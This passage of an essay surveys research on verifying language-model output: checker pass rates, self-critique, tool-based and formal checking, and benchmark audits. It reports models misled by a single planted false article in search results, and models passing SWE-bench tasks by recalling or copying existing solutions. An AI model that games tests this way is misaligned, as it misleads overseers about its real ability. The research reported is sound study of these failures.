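| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed more wrong answers than correct ones for every model, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty of one point for an error, the check raised all four scores. Even without the check, stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score under that penalty from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

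This experiment measures what a scoreboard would reward, but it doesn't show that developers would build more cautious models if the scoreboards changed. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how serious a mistake would be, so questions without a scoring rule are closer to everyday use. Incentives may also be only part of the problem. Under stated penalties of three and nine points, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They were given the rules and still overestimated how often they were right.

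### False premises and false documents

A user can also introduce an error by asking a question that assumes something false. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, tested eight models on 300 such premises. For example, a request to summarise Einstein's Nobel Prize speech assumed that he won for his theory of relativity, although he won mainly for his work on the photoelectric effect. Each premise was presented both on its own and within an ordinary task that included background, a required format and an instruction discouraging unrequested comments.

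GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the premises when they stood alone, but only 10.0% when they appeared within a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%, and Qwen3.5-Plus, the model least affected, fell from 98.7% to 79.7%. The instruction against comments probably accounts for some of the drop. The team also tried up to ten versions of the task for each premise, and their description suggests that one uncorrected reply counted as a failure. If so, a single request would go wrong less often than these figures imply.

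The models usually had the knowledge they needed, since they corrected most of the false premises when these appeared on their own. Chen and colleagues also found that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, gave the false words similarly low probabilities whether the premise appeared alone or within a task. On 134 premises that this model had failed to correct within a task, it made the correction only 20.5% of the time when told to check the facts. More accurate pretraining text would not help much, although post-training on examples of polite correction might.

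Models reject some false suggestions. *SemVerBench* (2026) tested models on 61 hard questions about the rules for matching software versions. A model can work out the answers to these questions for itself. Tentative false hints typically changed no more than two of a model's answers, while correct hints raised the accuracy of a Claude Sonnet model from 67% to 97%.

False documents can do more damage. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested six OpenAI models on small invented webs with 15,476 articles in total. The facts were invented too, so the models had to rely on what they read. Each model could search and read almost without limit. When the researchers placed a single false article at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, even though several other articles supported the true answer and usually none supported the false one. The models rarely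 searched further when sources disagreed and remained confident in their wrong answers.

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may do better. Because the facts were invented, the models also had no knowledge of their own to check the article against, but such knowledge doesn't always help. In *When Context Misleads* (2026), an older model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered 91.5% of a set of questions correctly without a document and 42.0% with a misleading one. Instructions to put the truth first and treat the document sceptically were not enough to prevent such errors.

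Some of these errors come from the instructions that a service gives its model. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports that a model answered 83.7% of questions correctly without documents. When told to answer only from the passages supplied, and given three that were true but irrelevant, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. If a supplied passage is false, following that instruction means giving a false answer, even when the model learned the correct one in training.

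Cleaning the training data therefore can't replace checking the output, and a checker needs different information for different errors. To catch an invented birthday, it needs a reliable source, or at least a second answer for comparison. To catch a false premise, it has to read the question as well as the answer. If the error came from a retrieved document, a checker that only compares the answer with that document will miss the error. The inequality implies that a model that is bad at telling true statements from false ones will also generate false ones, but it doesn't show that a second program would be better at telling them apart.

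## The argument for a separate checker

A second program can improve a language model's answers only if four premises hold. Fulmer's independent front ends depend on all four, and each premise needs a different kind of evidence.

1. The generator makes mistakes. Researchers measure this by scoring its answers against an answer key, and the SimpleQA results leave no doubt about it.
2. Judging an answer is easier than producing it. The theory of computation bears on this, and so do experiments in which the same model both solves problems and judges solutions.
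3. The checker's mistakes differ enough from the generator's. To test this, researchers need the checker's false pass rate on errors the generator really made, since a checker that has learned the same misconception will accept it.
4. Somebody can act on the verdict. A service might withhold a rejected answer, ask the generator to try again, or warn the user. The relevant test compares the whole system with and without the checker, at the same cost.

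The case for a separate checker depends heavily on the assumption that judging an output is easier than generating it, because that is the main reason to expect the checker to be right where the generator is wrong. A checker can still help when judging is no easier. Two equally good proofreaders, for example, catch more misprints than one because they miss different ones.

### What a pass is worth

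Let *p* be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, *t* the checker's true pass rate (the share of correct answers it accepts) and *f* its false pass rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). The share of correct answers among those that pass is then

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This is the formula for a filter on training data again, because a checker filters output in the same way.

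Suppose *t* is 0.9, *f* is 0.2, and the generator gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are correct. The checker passes 630 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, so about 91% of the passed answers are correct. On a harder subject, where only 100 of the 1,000 answers are correct, the same checker passes 90 correct answers and 180 wrong ones, so about 33% of the passed answers are correct.

| Correct before checking | Correct among passed answers | Correct among rejected answers |
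|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 70% |
| 70% | 91% | 23% |
| 30% | 66% | 5% |
| 10% | 33% | 1% |

In the bottom row, the checker removes 720 of the 900 wrong answers, but a passed answer is still twice as likely to be wrong as right. For 91% of passed answers there to be correct, the false pass rate would have to fall from 20% to just under 1%. A pass is therefore least reliable on the subjects where the generator is weakest. In the top row, a service that withholds rejected answers loses more correct answers than wrong ones.

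An average can hide the weak subjects. Suppose 750 of the 1,000 questions are easy, with 90% of the answers correct, and 250 are hard, with 10% correct. Overall, 70% of the answers are still correct, and 91% of the passed answers are still correct. But among the passed answers, about 98% are correct on the easy questions and only 33% on the hard ones.

A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *t*/*f*. Here that ratio is 4.5, so odds of one to nine become one to two. As with the filter, a pass raises the odds only if *t* is greater than *f*.

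A checker's *t* and *f* vary, though the example treats them as fixed. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models judged one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each verifier received the problem and a proposed solution but no answer key, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The true pass rate fell as problems got harder, while the false pass rate showed no consistent trend with difficulty. In the example, if *t* fell to 0.6 on the hard subject, only 25% of the passed answers would be correct.

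The false pass rate depended on which model made the mistake. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as verifier, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If a generator was right 70% of the time, a verifier that accepted every correct solution and 83% of the wrong ones would raise the share of correct solutions among those it accepted to only 74%. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models made more surface errors, such as self-contradictions, whereas stronger models tended to carry an early mistake consistently through a well-organised solution.

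Checking therefore helped most in the middle of the range. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B scored 10.3 percentage points below the larger Gemma2-27B without checking, and 2.5 points below it after GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. For the strongest generators, and for the easiest and hardest problems, checking added about ten points at most, whether the checker was GPT-4o or the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

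### Why judging can be easier than producing

It takes some searching to find two whole numbers greater than one whose product is 8,051, but only one multiplication to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Computer scientists study this difference through *NP*, the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check quickly. "Quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

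A standard example is graph colouring. Suppose 14 towns are joined by 17 roads, and each town must be given one of three colours so that no road joins two towns of the same colour. There are 3<sup>14</sup>, or about 4.8 million, ways to colour the towns, but checking a proposed colouring takes only 17 comparisons, one for each road. Some methods avoid trying every colouring, but no known method is fast for every large graph. Most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

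In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan applied a similar idea to ordinary software, studying programs that check their own results. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) reproduces Blum's definition. A checker receives a program and one input. If the program is correct on every input, the checker must almost always output "correct", and if the program is wrong on this input, the checker must almost always output "buggy". If the program is right on this input but wrong on others, either verdict is allowed. The user limits the chance of a wrong verdict to 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> by choosing any whole number *k*. With *k* = 20, the limit is less than one in a million.

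Every problem that a computer can solve has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program and compares the answers. This checker is pointless, because anyone with a correct program would just use that program. Kompella and Adleman require a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem, not counting the time the checked program takes when the checker calls it. This makes "judging is easier than producing" a condition that one can prove for a particular task.

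Their own checker is for a calculation used in encryption, the remainder when *a*<sup>*b*</sup> is divided by *m*. It relies on the rule that *a*<sup>*b*</sup> × *a*<sup>*c*</sup> = *a*<sup>*b*+*c*</sup>. For example, 2<sup>5</sup> is 32, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11. Suppose the program wrongly returns 7. The checker picks another power at random, say 3, and has the program calculate the remainders for 2<sup>3</sup> and 2<sup>8</sup>, which are 8 and 3. By the rule, 7 × 8 should leave a remainder of 3, but 56 leaves 1, so at least one of the program's three results is wrong.

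The checker can expose the mistake using the same faulty program, as long as the program gets most other powers right. The rule alone tests only whether the program is consistent, so a program that returned 1 for every power would pass, since 1 × 1 = 1. The full checker therefore starts with simple cases, such as whether the first power of 2 comes out as 2.

Another approach is to make the generator supply evidence with its answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that do this, including one that decides whether a graph's points can be split into two groups with no connection inside either group. A teacher could use it to divide a class into two teams so that no two pupils who quarrel are on the same team. The program either lists the teams or, if no such division exists, names an odd-numbered ring of pupils in which each quarrels with the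 next, such as three who all quarrel with one another. The teacher can check either answer without knowing how the program found it or why such a ring always exists when the class cannot be divided.

These results require an exact definition of a correct answer and a checker made of ordinary code that people have reason to trust. A chatbot seldom meets these conditions. McConnell and colleagues insist on very simple checkers so that people can trust them, whereas Blum and Kannan allow complicated ones and assume that they work. A language model used as a checker is far more complicated than either kind.

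### Where checking is no easier

For problems in NP, only "yes" answers are guaranteed to have short proofs that can be checked quickly. A valid three-colouring proves that a graph can be three-coloured, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every graph that can't be. Claims of completeness have the same difficulty. If a chatbot claims to list every medicine that interacts with a patient's prescription, a single omission proves it wrong, but confirming the list means searching for omissions, which repeats the original task.

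How hard this is depends on the form of the information. McConnell and colleagues give the example of searching a sorted list. If a register is in alphabetical order and Barnes directly follows Bailey, those two entries prove that it contains no Baker. If the register is out of order, they prove nothing. The quick check therefore works only if someone has already confirmed the order, which means reading the whole register.

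Proving an answer sometimes takes longer than finding it. In 2010 the best methods for deciding whether a network stays connected after losing any two points took time proportional to the network's size. According to McConnell and colleagues, the best method that also supplied evidence for a "yes" took time proportional to the square of the number of points. A "no" was easy to prove, because the program could name two points whose removal would disconnect the network.

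*Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) gives conditions under which verifying is easier than deciding for all theorems, including claims that no solution exists. The result requires either an idealised source of random answers or a new, unproven assumption about which problems are hard. It also concerns formal statements with specially constructed proofs, so it is little help in checking a list of medicines written in ordinary prose.

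If a mathematician writes out every step of a proof in a formal language, a program can check the steps one at a time. But most proofs leave out steps that the author considers obvious, so the checker has to reconstruct them. Length adds to the difficulty. A checker that wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps would accept a correct 300-step proof only about 5% of the time. A more lenient checker would be more likely to miss the one false step that invalidates a bad proof.

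A forecast cannot be compared with the correct answer until the event happens. If a chatbot predicts that a bridge will cost £40 million, a checker can test the arithmetic and look for missing items, but to judge the total it has to make its own estimate from the same information. Even after the event, a single outcome may not show whether the forecast was good. If the chatbot gave a 70% chance of rain on Saturday and the day was dry, it would take a long record of such forecasts to show that the chatbot forecasts badly.

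### GPT-4 as its own checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested whether GPT-4 could find and correct its own mistakes. They used the June 2023 version, so the scores are out of date, but the design is still useful because it separates the value of a verdict on an answer from the value of a criticism of it.

They used three kinds of task:

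- In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- In graph colouring, the player colours a small graph, such as the one with 14 points and 17 connections described above, which is one of their examples.
- In planning, the player lists the moves that turn one arrangement of objects into another. The version they used, Mystery Blocksworld, is a puzzle about stacking blocks in which unrelated words such as "attack" and "feast" replace the names of the moves.

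An ordinary program can check each kind of answer with certainty. For graph colouring, it just goes through the connections one by one.

In the self-critique test, GPT-4 proposed an answer, then judged and criticised it in response to a separate prompt. If GPT-4 rejected the answer, the criticism went into the next prompt with all the earlier attempts. This continued until GPT-4 accepted an answer or 15 rounds had passed. In a second test, an external program replaced GPT-4 as the checker and gave feedback that ranged from a bare "wrong" to a list of every error. In a third, GPT-4 received no feedback and got the original question again until the program accepted an answer.

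The published version, by Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), added Blocksworld in its normal wording. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved in each task.

| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Program says only "wrong" | Program names first error | Up to 15 fresh attempts, checked by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
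| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The external program raised the score on every task. In three of the four, detailed feedback made little difference, and 25 fresh attempts with no feedback did better than any kind of feedback. The 2024 version concluded that self-critique made results worse in every task and that the content of the criticism didn't matter. Ordinary Blocksworld is an exception to both claims, because self-critique raised the score there from 40% to 55%, and feedback naming the first error gave 87%, compared with 60% for feedback that the answer was wrong with no further detail. The 2025 version therefore limits its conclusions to most of the tasks.

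Stechly and colleagues also measured how accurately GPT-4 judged proposed answers.

| Task | True pass rate | False pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 3% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted a smaller share of correct answers than of wrong ones, so its approval was weak evidence that a colouring was wrong. In Mystery Blocksworld it rejected almost everything, so the loop discarded correct plans and went on to worse ones. Self-critique helped only in ordinary Blocksworld, where the rates were close to the 0.9 and 0.2 of the worked example.

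The Game of 24 result is harder to explain. GPT-4 judged these answers fairly well, but only 5% of first attempts were correct, so the formula implies that only about 29% of the answers it passed would be correct. That would still be an improvement, but the measured score fell from 5 problems to 3, which could be chance. Stechly and colleagues suggest that bad criticism also pushed later attempts away from the right answer. GPT-4 often proposed wrong corrections, and sometimes it worked out that an expression equalled 24 and then marked it wrong. Its criticisms of graph colourings referred to connections that weren't in the graph.

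Even a perfect checker could not help with problems that GPT-4 never solved. If every attempt at a graph had an independent 16% chance of success, 15 attempts would solve about 93% of the graphs. The measured figure was 40%, so GPT-4 must have solved some graphs fairly often and others hardly ever.

### Whether the analogy with NP applies to language models

Stechly and colleagues argue that optimism about self-critique rests on a mistaken use of complexity theory, which describes how much work an algorithm needs. If a language model mostly does "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles what it has seen before, that amount of work should be largely irrelevant. The model's success would depend instead on how closely the question resembled its training text, and checking an answer would not automatically be easier than producing one.

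Their planning results support this. Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld are the same puzzle in different words, so they have the same computational complexity. Yet GPT-4 accepted 85% of correct plans in Blocksworld, where the wording is familiar, and 3% in Mystery Blocksworld, where it is not.

But the argument applies only to the extent that the model is retrieving answers. A model that writes out its working can carry out a procedure, and a shorter procedure gives it fewer chances to make a mistake. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will complete a 20-step check without error about 82% of the time, but a 200-step search only about 13% of the time. The difference in work between checking and searching therefore matters for such a model, even though it is nothing like the idealised machine of complexity theory.

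*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to check solutions without learning to produce them. The proof concerns models that score an answer by how much training has changed the probability they give it. Such a model can score every correct answer above every wrong one while its chance of producing a correct answer grows by no more than a constant factor, so a chance that began at one in a billion could still be negligible. The researchers also trained models to check Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips that visit every point of a graph exactly once. The theorem does not establish that the two abilities are separate in the chatbots people use.

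In practice, solving and judging seem closely tied. Zhou and colleagues found that models which solved more problems were generally also better judges, and the relationship was almost linear for problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, judging accuracy soon levelled off as solving ability improved, at about 65% on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

The verifiers' written reasoning shows that they tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, which may explain this. That method is much like the trivial checker that Kompella and Adleman ruled out. On the hard problems, 39.1% of the wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A verifier that has to solve a problem to check an answer gives up the advantage that NP problems offer.

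For factual questions, the evidence that models verify answers better than they generate them is mixed. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found models no better at verifying than at generating on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and another that documents tasks on which they were worse at verifying. It argues that verifying is still easier than generating for facts, and links the first study's result to facts that the training text covers heavily. That is plausible, since a model that can already state a fact reliably has little to gain from recognising it.

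The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 write long working before they answer, which should help them check answers step by step. In additional tests with such models, Zhou and colleagues found that extended reasoning improved verification and changed how rejection of wrong answers varied with difficulty. However, the models still accepted fewer correct answers as problems got harder, and still had more trouble spotting the mistakes of stronger generators. These tests used exam-style questions rather than Stechly and colleagues' puzzles, so they don't show whether a newer model would still reject 96% of correct graph colourings. The false pass rate also depends on both the generator and the checker, which tend to improve together, so a rate measured on last year's generator may be too low for this year's.

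## Checking by tests, proofs and sources

In the GPT-4 puzzle experiments, an ordinary program raised the score on every task because it could check with certainty whether an answer was right. Few questions can be checked that well, but programmers can run code against tests, mathematicians can have a computer check a formal proof, and anyone can compare a claim with published sources. These methods catch many errors that a model misses in its own work, but they depend on someone having written the right tests, stated the right theorem or published accurate information.

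### What a tool adds to a model's own criticism

Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *CRITIC*, had language models check their answers with outside tools, in a loop of four steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It uses a tool to gather evidence about the answer, for example by writing a search query and reading the result.
3. It writes a critique in reply to the question "What's the problem with the above answer?"
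4. It revises the answer in light of the critique and returns to step 2, for up to three or four rounds.

For factual questions, the tool was a Google search that returned at most 400 characters from the top page. For mathematics, the model wrote a short program to calculate the answer, and the tool ran it and returned the result or error message. The team repeated the experiment without the tools to find out how much they contributed. The table gives the share of correct answers from the version of ChatGPT available in early 2023.

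| Question set | First answer | Loop without the tool | Loop with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (general facts) | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA (several facts combined) | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| TabMWP (mathematics with tables) | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

Most of the gain on the factual questions came from the search. On the mathematics, most of it came from the extra rounds, and the tool added only one or two points. This is probably because a search can return a fact the model lacked, whereas running a program with no known answer to compare against shows only whether it crashes and what number it outputs.

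The loop also replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. The model scored 62.0% on AmbigNQ with the ordinary loop, and 69.6% when the researchers used the answer key to make sure that it revised only wrong answers. The difference implies that the ordinary loop lost a correct answer on about 38 of the 500 questions.

In a third task, the model had to continue a piece of text without being offensive. The tool was Perspective, an online service that scores text for toxicity. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 19.2% to 4.0% with Perspective, but rose to 22.3% without it. Perspective supplied both the criticism and the final score, so the result shows that the model learned to write text that Perspective scores as less toxic. Human readers might have judged the text differently.

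### Letting only the checker decide

In CRITIC, the language model still interprets the tool's output and decides how to respond. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) take that decision away from the model in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. Their design relies on *sound* checkers, which have a false pass rate of zero, so every accepted answer is correct however bad the generator is.

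In LLM-Modulo, the language model proposes a plan, and a translation step puts it into a format the checkers can process. "Hard" checkers then test whether the plan meets firm requirements, such as staying within a budget or putting actions in a feasible order. "Soft" checkers, which can be language models, assess qualities such as style. The system outputs the plan only if every hard checker accepts it. Otherwise, it combines the problems the checkers found into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

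With this kind of feedback, GPT-4 solved 82% of ordinary block-stacking problems within 15 rounds, and 70% of problems about transporting packages. It solved only about 10% of block-stacking problems with disguised wording, because it seldom proposed a correct plan.

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that an ordinary planning program may be far more efficient where it can solve the problem directly. Their design suits problems for which people can write checks but have no solver, as is usual in programming.

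The guarantee also covers only the rules the checker uses. If the rules for a delivery plan leave out a bridge's weight limit, a sound checker will accept a plan that sends an overweight lorry across it. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that a language model could draft such rules and a human expert approve them, once for each field. The translation step can also introduce mistakes. If it turns "arrive by six in the evening" into six in the morning, the checker will assess a different plan from the one proposed.

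The paper's title makes a stronger claim than the design depends on. The evidence that language models can't plan came from models of 2023 and 2024, and one of those, Claude 3 Opus, solved 59% of the ordinary block puzzles when asked directly. More recent models have produced long mathematical proofs that a formal checker accepts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only retrieve approximate answers. The design is still useful if the generator is much better, as long as it is sometimes wrong.

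### Running code against tests

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass shows only that the program gave the expected result on that input. For example, a program that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year passes tests for 2023, 2024 and 2028, but it is wrong about 2100.

Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers, a common size, has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take nearly 600 years. Random tests can put a likely upper limit on how often a program fails. If a program fails on a share *q* of inputs, it passes *n* random tests with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A program that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests and a 5% chance of passing 300. This calculation doesn't cover kinds of input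 that the tests never include, and most programmers choose their tests by hand.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from real software projects, shows what can go wrong. A model receives a description of a fault and the project's code from before a programmer fixed it. Another program applies the model's change and runs tests that the model was not given. The change must pass all of them, including tests that failed before the original fix and tests that check that the rest of the software still works.

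OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. One test, for example, required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description had left out. The remaining seven had other faults.

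Tests of this kind reject correct work, so they lower the true pass rate. The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are one reason for failing. The 82 tasks still make up 16.4% of the full set. The audit gives no rate for tests that accept wrong work, and its sample is poorly suited to finding them, because a test that accepts almost anything would seldom cause a failure.

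OpenAI also found that some passes came from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled it in its written reasoning from the software's release notes. Every model tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. The tasks and their solutions are public and had ended up in the training data. A pass therefore no longer showed that a model could solve the problem unaided.

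OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer set with 731 public tasks. It then audited that set too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review by two separate methods.

| | AI agents, with a researcher's final decision | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
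| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4% of the set) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose main fault was tests that let incomplete fixes pass | 4.1% of the set | 9.4% |

The bottom row gives the share of tasks with tests weak enough to accept wrong work, which is not a false pass rate. That share could be too low, because neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%.

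The best models passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks, but even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% are unbroken. The models must therefore have passed some broken tasks, either because the tests were weak, because they guessed a hidden requirement, or because they had already seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Weak tests also matter in training, where developers use test results as rewards.

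### Checking a proof in Lean

Lean is a programming language in which people can write theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The author states the theorem using exact definitions, then supplies a proof. Lean accepts the proof only if each step follows from the definitions, accepted axioms or results it has already checked. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of a step, so a complete proof must contain no "sorry". It must also add no assumptions of its own.

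A proof that passes Lean's check establishes far more than code that passes its tests, because the proof covers every case the theorem mentions. Unless Lean itself has a bug, the formal statement is true, but it may not mean what its author intended. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so it defines 3 − 5 as 0 for them. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem about subtraction that means something different from the textbook theorem with the same wording. A mistaken condition can also make a theorem true only because nothing meets the condition, as with "Every even prime number greater than two is divisible by seven."

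A person therefore has to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, but not the proof, which can run to thousands of lines.

A further problem is that a model translating a proof from ordinary mathematical prose into Lean may correct an error, so Lean can accept the translation even though the original proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, which is true because the expression equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The model returned a proof with the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted it.

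The same mismatch occurs in research. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics, which asks whether the equations for a smoothly flowing fluid can break down. The company released a written proof and a Lean version, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differed. One step in the paper limits the size of a function's derivatives (its rates of change) using those of another function. To control the first two derivatives, the paper needs the first six of the other function, whereas the Lean version needs seven, so Lean checked a weaker claim than the paper's. In another step, the two versions differed in both the claim and the argument for it.

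Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, but they argue that it gives no assurance about the paper, which needs the same review as any other. They do not say that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. That is possible, but it supports the criticism, because mathematicians trying to learn from the paper would then be reading the proof that Lean had not checked.

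Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can translate every ambiguous mathematical text faithfully, because the general problem is harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. A mathematician can still compare an individual paper with its Lean file.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems and that the company grouped them into 372 families of related results. OpenAI warned that some of the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

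The warning proved justified within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. The sign error had invalidated the central argument in one of the three and a construction that the other two relied on. Three out of 722 counts only what people had found by then, so it is not an error rate. Lean would have rejected a proof containing that step, but a model translating the argument might have repaired it without reporting the change, as the example with the factors shows.

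Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the mathematical results OpenAI published to be correct or repairable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about those that Lean has not checked, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Knowing how often the model is right would help readers decide how far to trust an unchecked proof.

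Lean also can't check whether a result is new. Quartz (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten older problems, with Lean proofs that contained no "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof. Experts who read the accompanying paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent publications without properly citing them.

### Comparing a claim with sources

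Most chatbot statements have no tests or formal proofs, so a checker has to look them up. It splits the answer into individual claims, searches for a page about each one and selects a passage. A language model then decides whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. A pass means only that the model judged the passage to support the claim. The page may be wrong, or the model may have misread the passage.

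A simple calculation separates these two risks. Suppose a question has two competing answers, one true and one false, and the checker reads a single page that gives one of them. Let *s* be the probability that the page gives the true answer and *r* the probability that the model reads the page correctly. The checker accepts the true answer with probability

*t* = *sr* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *r*),

and the false one with probability *f* = 1 − *t*. For a well-documented fact, *s* might be 0.99. If *r* is 0.95, the checker accepts the true answer 94% of the time and the false one 6% of the time. For a popular misconception, *s* might be only 0.4. The checker then accepts the true answer 41% of the time and the false one 59% of the time, so its approval is evidence against a claim. Improving the reader makes this slightly worse. With *r* at 1, the figures are 40% and 60%, because a perfect reader repeats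 the page's mistake every time.

Bad data can also mislead a checker that searches for evidence. The search step in CRITIC read only the top page. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment with invented webs, a single false article in that position sharply cut GPT-5's accuracy. A checker that read only the top result would have had no other evidence. The experiment measured answers rather than a checker's verdicts, so it doesn't give a false pass rate, but a checker that searches the same web would encounter the same article.

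Reading more pages helps little if they copy one another, and a checker may not detect the copying. The book and the Wikipedia article that credit George Fuechsel with coining "garbage in, garbage out" may amount to one unsupported source, but a checker would have to compare their dates to detect this.

Even an accurate source can mislead a reader who doesn't know how it uses its terms. In October 2025, OpenAI's Kevin Weil announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A website devoted to the problems listed them as "open". The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, uses "open" to mean that he knows of no solution. GPT-5 had searched the mathematical literature and found published solutions that he had missed. A checker that relied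 on the website would have accepted the claim that the problems were unsolved, although a literature search would have refuted it.

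## Language models trained as critics

Many outputs, such as summaries of short stories, can't be checked with a test, a formal proof or a published source. Developers have therefore trained language models to read an output and describe its flaws. These critics find many flaws that people miss, but they also report flaws that don't exist, so their criticism needs checking too.

### Finding a flaw and naming it

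Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained an early critic at OpenAI, described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They paid people to write summaries of short passages and criticisms of other summaries, then fine-tuned a model to imitate both. For example, one summary described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the criticism was that the setting is a video game, because the king turns out to be "Minecraft Steve".

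The team then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, sometimes showing them eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, people found about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries the model had written, up from 54% without the critiques.

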